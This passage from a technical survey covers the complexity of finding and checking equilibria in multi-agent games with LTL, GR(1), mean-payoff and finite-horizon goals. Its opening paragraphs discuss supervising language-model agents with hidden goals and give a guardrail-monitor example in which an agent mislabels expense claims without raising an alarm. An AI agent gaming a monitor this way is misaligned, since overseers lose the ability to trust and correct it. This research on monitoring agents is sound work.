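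The example is easy to solve because it has one decision, known probabilities and a worker whose preferences the owner knows. A supervisor of language models may have none of these advantages. If the interaction is long and the agents cannot see the whole state, even E-Nash is undecidable. Hidden goals are a more basic difficulty, since all algorithms for rational synthesis and verification take the agents' goals as input. A controller that passes a check using the wrong goals may fail when the agents pursue their real ones. Rauba and colleagues recommend screening agents to learn what they want. Economists do this by offering options among which different types of agent would choose differently.

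*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) describes how to monitor agents while they act. It defines an agent's *guardrail* as a set of permitted strategies. The monitor raises an alarm when the agent's actions so far fit none of these strategies, which identifies the latest move as the one that left the set. With LTL goals, building the monitor is 2EXPTIME-complete, but the finished monitor processes each event only once.

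One way to choose the set is to permit every *best-effort* strategy. A strategy is best-effort if no alternative does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. The circumstances include only best-effort strategies of the other agents, so the definition refers to itself, but it always has a largest solution. Best-effort strategies always exist, so this approach avoids the temptation of chaos.

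A guardrail built from an agent's goal permits whatever serves that goal. In De Giacomo and colleagues' example, a traveller files an expense claim and labels it customer-facing or internal. An expense handler checks the documents of customer-facing claims, and a manager decides on internal ones. The traveller wants approval, and the software cannot verify the label. The best-effort traveller labels well-documented claims customer-facing and poorly documented ones internal, because the handler would probably reject claims with poor documents. The monitor raises no alarm, even though the label depends on the paperwork rather than the trip.

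## Restricting agents' goals to lower the cost, 2018 to 2026

With LTL goals, deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies a specification (E-Nash) is 2EXPTIME-complete. The difficulty comes both from the goal language, since every goal must be translated into a deterministic automaton, and from strategic reasoning, which requires finding punishments and a run that no loser can profitably leave. LTL synthesis for a single system is just as hard, so this result gives little indication of how much difficulty the strategic reasoning adds. Gutierrez and colleagues call the high complexity a key barrier to wider use of rational verification, and they measured how much of that complexity remains when the goals are simpler.

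### Goals about what happens infinitely often

*General reactivity of rank 1*, or GR(1), is a fragment of LTL made up of formulas of the form "if each of ψ₁ to ψₘ holds infinitely often, then each of φ₁ to φₙ holds infinitely often". These conditions contain no temporal operators, so each describes a single moment.

A client of the bus arbiter could have the goal "if client 1 requests the bus infinitely often and client 2 is idle infinitely often, then client 1 gets a grant infinitely often". If client 2 is never idle, client 1 achieves this goal even if it never gets a grant, so the modeller has to choose the left-hand side with care. The left-hand side can also be empty, as in the peer-to-peer network, where each agent wants to download successfully infinitely often. The goals at the loading dock also fit the format, because the served states are final and reaching one is therefore the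 same as being in it infinitely often.

Whether a run satisfies a GR(1) formula depends only on which states it visits infinitely often. Punⱼ, the set of states from which the other agents can keep agent j from its goal, therefore consists of states of the game itself, and the algorithm does not have to run an automaton for each goal alongside the game, which LTL goals would require.

To punish agent j, the others must make every ψ hold infinitely often while some φ holds only finitely often. An algorithm can solve this game by keeping one pointer to the next ψ in the list and another to the next φ. Each pointer advances when its condition holds and returns to the start after the last one. The pointers multiply the number of states by only m·n. A state gets the number 0 if the φ-pointer has just completed a round, 1 if only the ψ-pointer has, and 2 otherwise. Agent j achieves its goal exactly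 when the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. This is a parity game with three numbers, which older algorithms already solve in polynomial time.

Gutierrez and colleagues' proof sketch needs a small repair. It gives the punishers strategies that depend only on the current state, but they sometimes need memory. Suppose the punishers must make both "left" and "right" happen infinitely often, and play keeps returning to a state where they choose one of the two. A strategy without memory always makes the same choice there, so one of the conditions fails and agent j wins. The punishers can instead keep the ψ-pointer in memory, and the theorem still holds.

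The rest of the algorithm is the same as for reachability goals, except that the run it finds must also satisfy the specification. If the specification is an LTL formula, this last step is LTL model checking, and E-Nash with GR(1) goals is PSPACE-complete, as is LTL model checking itself. E-Nash is PSPACE-hard even with a single agent whose goal always holds, because every run is then an equilibrium and the question is whether some run satisfies the formula.

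If the specification is also a GR(1) formula, the problem is polynomial for a fixed number of agents. A simple algorithm fixes in advance how each agent's goal is met or missed. For a winner, either every φ holds infinitely often or one particular ψ eventually stops holding. For a loser, every ψ holds infinitely often and one particular φ eventually stops holding. These choices determine which states the run must eventually avoid and which conditions must keep recurring, and a graph search can check whether such a run exists. Each agent multiplies the number of combinations by m + n + 1. With two φ and two ψ conditions per agent, there are 125 combinations for three agents and about 95 trillion for twenty.

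This growth is hard to avoid in general. A co-Büchi goal is a GR(1) formula whose right-hand side can never hold, so Ummels's NP-hardness proof for turn-based games with many agents also applies to GR(1) goals.

GR(1) cannot express "no clash ever happens" or "the dock serves agent 1 within five rounds", because no finite part of a run affects whether a GR(1) formula is true. It also cannot directly express that every request gets a grant. "If requests come infinitely often, so do grants" is weaker, since a run with one request and no grant satisfies it. A designer can often solve this by adding a variable to the game that records whether a request is waiting. The goal then becomes "infinitely often, no request is waiting". This variable serves the same purpose as Finkbeiner's two-state automaton. But each such variable can double the number of states, and the designer has to find by hand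 the small automaton that an LTL algorithm would construct.

### Goals about averages

Gutierrez and colleagues also study agents that maximise a *mean payoff*. Every state has an integer weight for each agent, and the agent's payoff is the long-run average of the weights along the run. The average may never settle, so the definition uses its lower limit. For example, if an agent's weights along a run are one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the average keeps swinging between about ⅔ and ⅓, and the payoff is ⅓.

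Suppose the loading dock reopens after every round and the agents receive these weights.

| Result of the round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| served 1 | 3 | 0 |
| served 2 | 0 | 3 |
| clash | −1 | −1 |
| free | 0 | 0 |

If the agents take turns, each averages 1.5. Agent 2 can punish agent 1 by always going, which limits agent 1's average to 0, and agent 1 can guarantee itself at least 0 by always waiting. The same is true with the agents swapped, so a run is an equilibrium outcome exactly when both agents average at least 0.

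Clashing forever gives each agent −1, so it is no longer an equilibrium. The weights can express that a clash is worse than going unserved, which the dock's original goals could not. But waiting forever is now an equilibrium, even though either agent could go and collect 3 immediately. The other agent would respond by going in every later round, and a single 3 does not change the long-run average.

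For mean-payoff goals, an algorithm picks a minimum payoff for each agent from a finite set, the values to which the other agents can hold it from the various states. The algorithm then deletes the joint actions from which an agent could, by deviating, reach a state where the others can no longer hold it to its minimum. Among the remaining joint actions, it looks for a run that satisfies the specification and gives every agent at least its minimum. Such a run may have to combine several cycles, as when the dock serves the two agents alternately, and the algorithm finds the proportions by solving linear inequalities. E-Nash is PSPACE-complete with an LTL specification and NP-complete with a GR(1) specification.

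A designer may also want an equilibrium that is good for the agents. *Utilitarian* social welfare is the sum of their payoffs, and *egalitarian* social welfare is the payoff of the worst-off agent. At the dock, taking turns and always serving agent 1 both give a sum of 3, but the worst-off agent gets 1.5 when they take turns and 0 when agent 1 is always served. Deciding whether some equilibrium reaches a given level of either measure is PSPACE-complete with LTL specifications and NP-complete with GR(1). The welfare requirement doesn't change these classes because it only adds linear inequalities to the search. Even if such an equilibrium exists, the agents could still settle on a worse one, such as waiting forever at this dock.

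Mean payoffs are a poor way to express safety. A million clashes at the beginning of a run do not change the mean payoff. Even infinitely many do not change it if they become rare enough, for instance if they happen only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A designer who cares about every clash has to forbid clashes in the specification, which can be done in LTL.

### Goals that a finite run can settle

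Many tasks, such as delivering a parcel, come to an end. *Verification and Realizability in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2022) studies agents whose goals concern finite runs. The game still goes on forever, but an agent succeeds as soon as some finite beginning of the run satisfies its goal. Designers can write such goals in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs. The paper instead takes automata as input, because an automaton's size shows how much complexity the goal language adds.

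They compare deterministic and nondeterministic automata with *alternating* automata, which can guess between moves and also split into copies that must all accept.

Suppose a gate's scanner reads one n-bit badge number per round. An agent wants the number read when the gate first opens to match one read in an earlier round.

- An alternating automaton guesses the round in which the number appeared earlier and splits into n copies. Each copy remembers one bit and compares it with the same bit when the gate opens.
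- A nondeterministic automaton can also guess the round, but it has to remember the whole number.
- A deterministic automaton cannot guess which number will matter, so it has to remember the set of all numbers that the scanner has read.

| Automaton | States for n bits | States for n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 2n + 2 | 12 |
| Nondeterministic | 2ⁿ + 2 | 34 |
| Deterministic | 2^(2ⁿ) + 2 | 4,294,967,298 |

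A 2021 result shows that deciding whether a W-equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete when goals are given as deterministic automata. The algorithm again computes a punishing region for each loser, here by solving a game on the states of that loser's automaton. It then searches for a run that satisfies all the winners' goals, tracking the state of every automaton and which winners have yet to achieve theirs. There are exponentially many combinations of these, but the search can generate them as needed.

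Rivalry is not what makes this problem PSPACE-hard. If W contains every agent, nobody has a reason to deviate, and the question is only whether some run satisfies all the goals. This includes the well-known PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether several deterministic automata accept a common word. (A special final letter makes them all accept at the same moment.)

A table with an entry for every joint action would make even a simple automaton exponentially large in the number of agents. Rajasekaran and Vardi therefore introduce *bounded-channel* automata, whose moves depend on the actions of only some of the agents.

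With nondeterministic automata the problem is EXPTIME-complete, and with alternating ones it is 2EXPTIME-complete. The increase here comes from the punishing games, because the algorithm must determinize the automaton before using it in a game, as in LTL synthesis. Determinization can make a nondeterministic automaton exponentially larger and an alternating one doubly exponentially larger.

An LTLf formula translates into an alternating automaton of polynomial size, so a finite horizon alone does not remove the double exponential. The reduction in complexity comes from asking designers for deterministic automata, and it occurs only when those automata are small. For the badge goal, the designer would have to supply an automaton with over four billion states. Checking strategies already written down is PSPACE-complete for all three kinds.

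These goals cannot express that something must continue forever or never happen, because once an agent achieves its goal, nothing that happens later can undo it. The choice of W partly makes up for this. Rajasekaran and Vardi suggest requiring an agent with a harmful goal to lose. If a saboteur's goal is "a clash happens" and the saboteur is outside W, then no clash happens in a W-equilibrium, and the saboteur cannot cause one by changing only its own strategy.

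The table lists the results for these goals together with the earlier ones for LTL and for turn-based games.

| Agents' goals | Required of the equilibrium | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL formula | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL formula | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) formula | polynomial for a fixed number of agents |
| Mean payoff | LTL formula | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) formula | NP-complete |
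| Deterministic automaton, finite runs | given winners | PSPACE-complete |
| Nondeterministic automaton, finite runs | given winners | EXPTIME-complete |
| Alternating automaton, finite runs | given winners | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Reachability, co-Büchi or parity, turn-based | given winners | NP-complete |
| Büchi, turn-based | given winners | in P |

### Parity and mean-payoff games are now in P

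For parity and mean-payoff goals, computing the punishments means solving two-player games whose complexity was uncertain for decades. Both kinds of game are in NP and in coNP, because whichever player wins has a winning strategy that depends only on the current state, and this strategy is a short proof of the win. Checking the proof means fixing the strategy and looking for a cycle in the resulting graph on which that player would lose. These games are among the few natural problems known to be in both classes but not known to be solvable in polynomial time.

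Parity games translate into mean-payoff games. For example, in a game with ten states, each numbered 0, 1 or 2, these numbers can become the weights 100, −10 and 1. A cycle that visits each state at most once then has a positive sum exactly when its smallest number is even, because the weight for that number outweighs up to nine weights for larger numbers. The known reduction is from parity games to mean-payoff games, so the 2017 quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games did not cover mean-payoff games. Gutierrez and colleagues reversed the direction when they wrote that mean-payoff games reduce to parity games and were therefore solvable in quasipolynomial time.

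The first quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games appeared in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue dated 7 October, lists OpenAI's algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, independently reached a quasipolynomial bound by a more general method, which repeatedly shrinks a box containing a function's fixed point. The values of these games are such fixed points.

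Strategy iteration, a classical method that keeps improving one player's strategy until no improvement is left, is usually very fast in practice despite its slow worst case. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) helps to explain why. It proves that a variant takes polynomial time on average when the weights of any game are changed slightly at random, so slow instances are rare and small changes to their weights usually make them fast to solve.

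In November, OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of optimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier algorithms were only weakly polynomial, so the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the input. The number of operations in a strongly polynomial algorithm doesn't depend on the number of digits.

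Mean-payoff games are closely connected to linear programming. Soleymani and Farina list them as equivalent to the feasibility of *tropical* linear inequalities, which use the maximum in place of addition and addition in place of multiplication, such as max(x + 3, y) ≤ z + 1. Replacing x, y and z with the powers X = tˣ, Y = tʸ and Z = tᶻ of a very large number t turns this into the ordinary linear inequality t³X + Y ≤ tZ, up to a constant factor, because the largest term dominates the sum.

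This connection alone does not put mean-payoff games in P. A weight of one billion takes ten digits to write, but with t = 10 it becomes a number with a billion and one digits. The new algorithm needs few operations on such numbers, but each operation could take exponential time. A program could store each number as a short series of additions, subtractions and multiplications instead of writing it out. It would then have to decide whether the result of such a series is positive, a problem known as PosSLP, which the linear-programming algorithm does not make easier.

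In *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility*, Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra (2024) translated parity, mean-payoff and simple stochastic games into semidefinite programming, which generalises linear programming. This did not give a polynomial-time algorithm for the games, because nobody had one for the exact version of semidefinite programming.

A different result from November 2026 does put both games in P. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information separately from the one for linear programming. In these games, two players take turns and chance decides some of the moves. In the simplest version, a *simple stochastic game*, one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it.

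Mean-payoff games reduce to simple stochastic games in two steps. The first discounts future rewards by an amount small enough not to change who wins. The second replaces the discount with a small chance that the game stops in each round, and higher rewards make it more likely to stop at the target. Parity games reduce to mean-payoff games, so they also reduce to simple stochastic games. In *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, Berthon, Katoen and Zhou reduce parity games directly, even those with chance moves.

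*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026), published the same month as the new algorithm, still calls a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games a major open problem. It studies games in which both players move simultaneously and may randomise, which the new algorithm does not cover. It shows that deciding whether a player can secure a given value in such a game is at least as hard as PosSLP. Near-optimal strategies may need probabilities so small that writing them down takes exponential space. E-Nash with deterministic strategies avoids this difficulty because a deviating agent replies to a fixed plan, which makes the punishing game turn-based.

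For equilibria, the new algorithm helps most when there are few agents. Ummels had shown that the problem is in UP ∩ co-UP for parity goals and a bounded number of agents. It is now in P, because an algorithm can try every set of winners, solve one parity game per agent and search the remaining graph in polynomial time. The problem is still NP-complete when the number of agents is unbounded, and still 2EXPTIME-complete with LTL goals.

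## Checking whether given strategies form an equilibrium, 2022 to 2026

A designer who already has a program for every agent only needs to check whether the programs form an equilibrium. The input is a game, a set W of agents and one transducer per agent, and the question is whether the transducers form a W-equilibrium. The transducers already determine how each agent reacts to a deviation, so there are no punishing strategies to compute. For some kinds of goals, checking is much easier than deciding whether an equilibrium exists.

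### Running all the strategies, then freeing one agent

In their 2022 paper on goals that a finite run can settle, Rajasekaran and Vardi use a method with two parts:

1. Run all the transducers together from the initial state, and check that every agent in W reaches its goal.
2. For each agent j outside W, let j choose any action in every round while the other transducers keep running. Check that no sequence of choices leads to j's goal.

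Part 2 also confirms that j loses when nobody deviates, since j's free choices include the actions that its own transducer would have picked.

The run in part 1 is infinite, but how it continues depends only on the state of the game and the memory states of the transducers. If there are N combinations of these, the run starts to repeat within N steps, so an agent that has not reached its goal by then never will.

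Suppose both agents at the dock always go, and W is empty. Play moves from *free* to *clash* and stays there, so neither agent wins. If agent 2 always goes, agent 1 can only reach *clash* by going or *served 2* by waiting. Both states are final and neither is agent 1's goal. The same holds for agent 2, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

If both agents always wait, play stays in *free* and again nobody wins. But if agent 1 goes while agent 2 still waits, agent 1 reaches *served 1* immediately, so these strategies fail the check.

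The search must track the other agents' memory as well as the state of the game. Suppose agent 1 always waits and agent 2 uses the transducer for "wait in the first round, then always go". The dock then serves agent 2 in the second round. The dock would serve agent 1 if it went in the first round, so agent 1 can win by deviating and this profile is not an equilibrium. If agent 1 first went in the second round, the two agents would clash. The dock is in the state *free* both times, and only agent 2's memory differs.

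### Little memory, perhaps much time

The number of joint memory states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Twenty agents with ten memory states each have 10²⁰ joint memory states. A program that visited a billion of these per second would need over 3,000 years to visit them all. Storing one bit for each, to mark it as visited, would take 12.5 million terabytes.

A single joint memory state takes only 80 bits, however, at four bits per agent. The search can guess a path one step at a time and remember only the current combination and the number of steps so far. Savitch's method then replaces the guessing and needs roughly the square of this memory. Checking is therefore in PSPACE, though the running time may be even longer than that of a program that visits every combination once. (A combination also takes few bits if circuits describe the game and the transducers, so the search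 works there too.)

In the 2022 paper, the agents' goals are automata. Deciding whether a W-equilibrium exists becomes harder as the automata become more concise, but checking given strategies is PSPACE-complete whether the automata are deterministic, nondeterministic or alternating.

A checker can use nondeterministic automata. It looks for a sequence of actions with which j succeeds, and a nondeterministic automaton accepts if *some* sequence of guesses works, so the checker can search for the actions and the guesses together. It does not need to compute punishments, which would require deterministic automata that can be far larger.

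An alternating automaton still has to be translated into a nondeterministic one, which may have exponentially many states. But each new state is a set of old ones, so storing it takes one bit per old state, or only 12 bits for the goal about five-bit badge numbers.

Rajasekaran and Vardi also save time by checking the agents separately. If ten agents have goal automata with 2²⁰ states each, a search that tracked all the goals at once would face 2²⁰⁰ combinations of goal states, while ten separate searches would face only 2²⁰ states each. Both approaches use polynomial space, so the complexity class does not reflect this difference.

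### One agent for each tape cell

Checking is also PSPACE-hard, because n small transducers can together carry out any computation that fits into n memory cells. Rajasekaran and Vardi prove this by taking a Turing machine with an n-cell tape and assigning one agent to each cell. In every round, agent i's action is the content of cell i, together with the machine's internal state if the head is on that cell. Each step of the machine changes only the cell under the head and moves the head to a neighbouring cell, so agent i can work out its next action from what it and its two neighbours did in the previous round. If a cell can have c different contents, about c³ memory states are enough.

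In the table below, three agents simulate a machine that adds one to the binary number 011. In the state *carry*, the machine replaces a 1 with a 0 and moves left. When it finds a 0, it writes a 1 and moves back to the right in the state *return*.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, *carry* |
| 2 | 0 | 1, *carry* | 0 |
| 3 | 0, *carry* | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, *return* | 0 |

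Agent 2 adds *carry* to its action in round 2 because agent 3 had a 1 and *carry* in round 1, so the head must have moved left.

Before the machine accepts, it fills the tape with stars, an otherwise unused symbol, and stops in the rightmost cell. Each agent's goal is for its cell to be blank at the start and contain a star later, and the goals of the first and last agents also involve the machine's starting and accepting states. All agents win exactly when the machine accepts. If W contains every agent, nobody is left who could gain by deviating, so the transducers form a W-equilibrium exactly when the machine accepts.

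The difficulty here lies entirely in determining who wins. About fifty agents with small transducers can simulate a machine that counts through all 50-digit binary numbers, which takes over 10¹⁵ steps, before it writes the first star.

Finding an equilibrium in the same game would be trivial, because all the agents win if they start with a blank tape and write stars in the second round. Someone looking for an equilibrium can settle for simple strategies like these, but a checker must handle any strategies it is given. This helps explain why checking can be as hard as finding, as it is for deterministic goal automata.

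Bruyère and Raskin (2025), in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*, give a second proof, in which the outcome of the given strategies is obvious and the hard part is checking whether an agent can gain by deviating. Each state of their turn-based game records the machine's internal state and head position, while each agent's transducer stores the content of that agent's cell. The game therefore needs only about as many states as the number of internal states times the number of cells. The agent whose cell is under the head moves next. It reads the cell's content, updates it and moves play to the state for the machine's next step.

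An additional agent moves first and can either start the simulation or end the game. Its transducer ends the game, but the agent prefers any run in which the machine accepts. The other agents have no preferences, so the profile is an equilibrium exactly when the machine does not accept. The two proofs show that each part of the method can be PSPACE-hard on its own.

### One machine or many

Brice and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in their 2023 paper on testing controllers. They show that checking whether a complete strategy profile is a Nash or subgame-perfect equilibrium takes polynomial time for parity goals, for agents who want to reach a target as soon as possible, and for average and discounted rewards.

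The results do not conflict, because the inputs are different. Brice and colleagues represent the whole profile as one machine, which reads the states and determines the move of whichever agent is next. If this machine has N memory states, the search covers at most N combinations for each state of the game, which is polynomial in the size of the input. Twenty separate transducers with ten states each have only 200 states in total, but an equivalent single machine may need 10²⁰. The search graph is essentially the same in both papers. It is about as large as the input when the profile is given as a single machine, but can be exponentially larger than the input when the profile is given as separate transducers.

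The appropriate representation depends on where the strategies come from. Programs by different owners arrive separately, while an algorithm that constructs an equilibrium may produce a single machine. Ummels showed that for parity goals with k agents and n states, a machine of size on the order of k·n is enough, so checking such an equilibrium takes little computation.

The owners could also give every agent a copy of this machine. All copies start in the same memory state and read the same states of the game, so their memories always agree, even after a deviation. The number of joint memory states that can occur therefore grows exponentially with the number of agents only if the agents remember different things. If twenty agents run copies of a ten-state machine, only 10 of the 10²⁰ joint memory states can occur.

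The complexity also depends on whether the checker is given every agent's strategy. If it is given only a controller's program and must consider every equilibrium among the other agents, the problem is coNP-complete for parity goals.

With numerical payoffs, the checker compares the payoffs of runs instead of looking for a goal state. Take the dock that reopens after every round, where an agent gets 3 for being served, −1 for a clash and 0 otherwise. Suppose agent 1 goes in odd rounds and agent 2 in even ones, whatever has happened before. Each averages 1.5. If agent 1 deviates, it can get at most 3 in odd rounds and at most 0 in even ones, where going would cause a clash. It therefore can't average more than 1.5, and neither can agent 2, so the schedule is an equilibrium without any punishment. In general, the checker lets one agent at a time deviate while the others keep their strategies,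 and looks for a reachable cycle that gives that agent a higher average than the planned run. This takes polynomial time.

The machine may also leave some choices open, as a written protocol does. It then describes many profiles, perhaps infinitely many, and all of them must be checked for equilibrium. Brice and colleagues do this with a *deviation game*, which builds two runs side by side. One follows the protocol throughout, and in the other a single agent deviates. The protocol fails if, in some pair of runs, the deviating agent gets more than it would have got by complying. For most payoffs, this can still be checked in polynomial time.

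Energy games are the exception, because checking can be coNP-complete there. A small game shows why for subgame-perfect equilibria. One agent, which is always satisfied, goes through a list of numbers and decides for each whether to add it to agent 1's store of fuel. Agent 1 then chooses between a road that uses t units of fuel and one that uses t + 1, and its strategy is to take the road that needs more. With more than t units it has enough for either road, and with less than t it runs out on both. Switching roads would help it only if it had exactly t. The profile therefore fails to be subgame-perfect exactly when some of the numbers on the list add up to t, and deciding whether such numbers exist is NP-complete.

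### Preferences defined by automata

Each kind of payoff in these results needs its own algorithm for comparing runs. Bruyère and Raskin instead use one method for many kinds of payoff. They define an agent's preferences with a deterministic parity automaton that reads two runs, one state from each per step, and accepts the pair if the agent strictly prefers the second run.

Such automata can express ordinary win-or-lose goals, the goal of reaching a target as soon as possible, and priorities such as "reach the target quickly, and among equally quick runs prefer those that visit the depot infinitely often". They cannot express average rewards in general.

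At the dock, an automaton can encode that agent 1 prefers being served to any other outcome and likes a clash least. If both agents always go, the planned run ends in *clash*. Agent 1 can make play end in *served 2* by waiting instead. The automaton accepts this pair of runs, so the clash is no longer an equilibrium.

To check a profile, the algorithm lets one agent at a time deviate while the others keep their strategies, and searches for a run that this agent prefers to the planned one. It runs the preference automaton on both runs as it generates them from the transducers. If the agent has a preferred run, there is also one that eventually repeats itself, so the algorithm only needs to look for a path that leads into a suitable cycle. The path may be exponentially long, but storing each position takes only polynomially many bits. Checking therefore stays PSPACE-complete with these more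 general preferences.

An automaton can also describe inconsistent preferences, such as preferring run x to y, y to z and z to x. Bruyère and Raskin show that testing whether preferences are consistent is NL-complete, so it can be done in polynomial time. Their algorithms for checking profiles and runs also work for inconsistent preferences.

Sometimes a designer knows only how the agents behave when none of them deviates and wants to know whether any equilibrium produces this behaviour. The input is then a run, written as a finite beginning followed by a cycle that repeats forever. Because the strategies are not given, an algorithm has to determine whether the other agents could punish each possible deviation. Bruyère and Raskin do this by solving one parity game of polynomial size per agent, which places the problem in both NP and coNP. They also show that it is at least as hard as solving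 parity games. The polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games that Kalai listed in November 2026 also applies to parity games, so this problem is in P too.

Checking a run thus appears to be easier than checking a complete set of strategies, which is PSPACE-complete. This is plausible because the run is written out in full, whereas separate transducers can describe a run exponentially longer than they are.

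### Random events and a fixed horizon

In all these games, a given profile produces a single run, as does any deviation from it, but this changes if chance decides some of the moves. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, study games that stop after a fixed number of rounds, called the horizon. Transitions may be random, and agents may randomise their actions. Each agent wants to maximise its probability of reaching a goal state before the game stops.

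Such a game always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which *backward induction* can find. It starts with the last round, where each agent only has to consider the immediate result, and works back to the first, using the results already computed for later rounds. Because an equilibrium always exists, Rajasekaran and Vardi ask how hard it is to check whether a given profile is one.

They prove that checking a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, while checking a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE. Subgame perfection is the stronger requirement, yet it is easier to check unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME, which they call "highly counterintuitive".

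An example is a game with one agent and two decisions. In state a, the agent can stop, which wins with probability ½, or continue to state b. In b, it can go left, which wins with probability p, or right, which always loses. The agent's strategy is to stop in a and to go right if it reaches b.

| p | Best chance from b | Best chance from a | Subgame-perfect? | Nash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | ¼ | ½ | no | yes |
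| ¾ | ¾ | ¾ | no | no |

In both rows, the strategy is not subgame-perfect, because going left in b is better than going right. A checker can detect this from that decision alone. For Nash equilibrium, only the agent's chance from the start matters, so the checker has to determine how well the agent could do by continuing and then playing optimally. Here this takes one comparison, but if b were the beginning of a long game, it could require finding the best combination of exponentially many decisions.

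This advantage carries over to every game with a fixed horizon. By the one-shot deviation principle, if a profile is not subgame-perfect, some agent can improve its chances from some point on by changing only its action at that point. One such point is the latest situation in which an agent's strategy does not achieve its best possible chance. The strategy is already optimal from the next round on, so a different current action must do better.

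The PSPACE algorithm guesses a situation, an agent and a new action, then compares the agent's chances with and without that action. A situation consists of the game state, the memory states of all transducers and the round number, so there are exponentially many situations. For each situation, a linear equation gives the agent's chance as a weighted average of its chances in the next round. Because the round number always increases, no situation can recur, and the equations have exactly one solution.

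Parallel algorithms solve N linear equations in time polynomial in log N, and an ordinary computer can simulate them with memory polynomial in log N. Exponentially many equations therefore need only polynomial memory, as long as the algorithm recomputes the coefficients as needed instead of storing them. The two chances may have exponentially many digits, so the algorithm computes and compares them one digit at a time.

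To check a Nash equilibrium, an algorithm must let the deviating agent choose freely in every situation. The equations then contain a maximum over the agent's actions and are no longer linear. In a deterministic game, the checker could guess a deviation step by step, because a deviation produces only one run. With chance moves, the agent may need a different reply to every random event, so a deviation is a tree that can be too large to store in polynomial memory.

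### Why checking a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard

The proof again uses one agent per tape cell, but the machine is now alternating. An additional agent makes the friendly player's choices, and a fair coin makes the hostile player's. The additional agent reaches its goal if the machine accepts.

Before the simulation begins, this agent may choose a lottery instead. The lottery reaches the goal with probability ¾ in each round until it succeeds or the game stops, so with r rounds left it fails with probability 1/4ʳ. In the profile to be checked, the agent takes the lottery.

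- If the machine accepts, suitable friendly choices lead to acceptance however the coin lands. The agent would win with certainty by starting the simulation, so the profile is not an equilibrium.
- If the machine does not accept, at least one sequence of coin tosses leads to failure whatever the agent chooses. There are at most r tosses, so the simulation fails with probability at least 1/2ʳ. The lottery is better, and the profile is an equilibrium.

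For r = 10, the lottery fails about once in a million attempts and the non-accepting simulation at least once in about a thousand.

The proof does not work for subgame-perfect equilibria. The additional agent's strategy also specifies what the agent would do during the simulation, and these choices may be bad even if taking the lottery is right. The profile could then fail to be a subgame-perfect equilibrium whether or not the machine accepts.

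A designer who needs only a Nash equilibrium can still use the PSPACE test, since every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. If the test fails, the profile may or may not be a Nash equilibrium, as the two rows of the table show. The test may save less time in practice than the complexity classes suggest, because known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case too.

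### What these results assume about the input

The complexity gap between the two kinds of equilibrium depends on how the input specifies the horizon. Rajasekaran and Vardi write it in binary, so twenty digits can specify a million rounds. The simulation relies on this compact encoding because the machine may take exponentially many steps. If the horizon were at most polynomial in the size of the rest of the input, a recursive algorithm could compute the agent's best chance by exploring one sequence of events at a time and reusing its memory. Checking a Nash equilibrium would then be in PSPACE as well.

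The model also gives every probability in the input the same fixed number of binary digits. Programs usually store numbers this way, and it limits how many digits the computed probabilities can have. But it excludes probabilities such as ⅓, and some games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities. Programs that round such probabilities no longer form an exact equilibrium, so the test may reject them even if no agent could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. A test for ε-equilibrium, which tolerates small gains, would be more useful for real programs.

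Finally, at most b agents can influence each transition, where b is a fixed number. With twenty agents, two actions each and b = 2, the input lists only 4 joint actions per state instead of 1,048,576. Both algorithms also work without this limit, but the input may then be exponentially large in the number of agents, so an algorithm that takes exponential time in the input size could take doubly exponential time in the number of agents. The EXPTIME-hardness proof works even with b = 1, where the game is turn-based.

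The agents may randomise their actions but not their memory updates, so anyone who has seen the states so far can work out every agent's current memory state from its transducer. Rajasekaran and Vardi leave open the case where the updates are random and private, in which a deviating agent would have to act without knowing what the others remember. They also ask whether subgame-perfect equilibria are still easier to check in games with no time limit. It was still unknown in May 2026 whether a Nash equilibrium always exists in such games.

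## Transition tables and circuits in equilibrium problems, 2015 to 2026

The complexity of checking a strategy profile depends on whether the strategies are given as one machine or as many, and at least as much on the format of the game. In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (2015), Patricia Bouyer, Romain Brenguier, Nicolas Markey and Michael Ummels proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game with simultaneous moves and reachability goals has an equilibrium with given winners. In February 2026, Rajasekaran and Vardi placed what looks like the same problem in P, and argued that the earlier completeness claim combines results about two different models. Both papers describe games by transition tables, but they differ on whether an agent with nothing to decide in a state must still have two actions there.

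### A game in which one agent makes every choice

The hardness proof of 2015 starts from a formula that is an AND of clauses, for example

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃).

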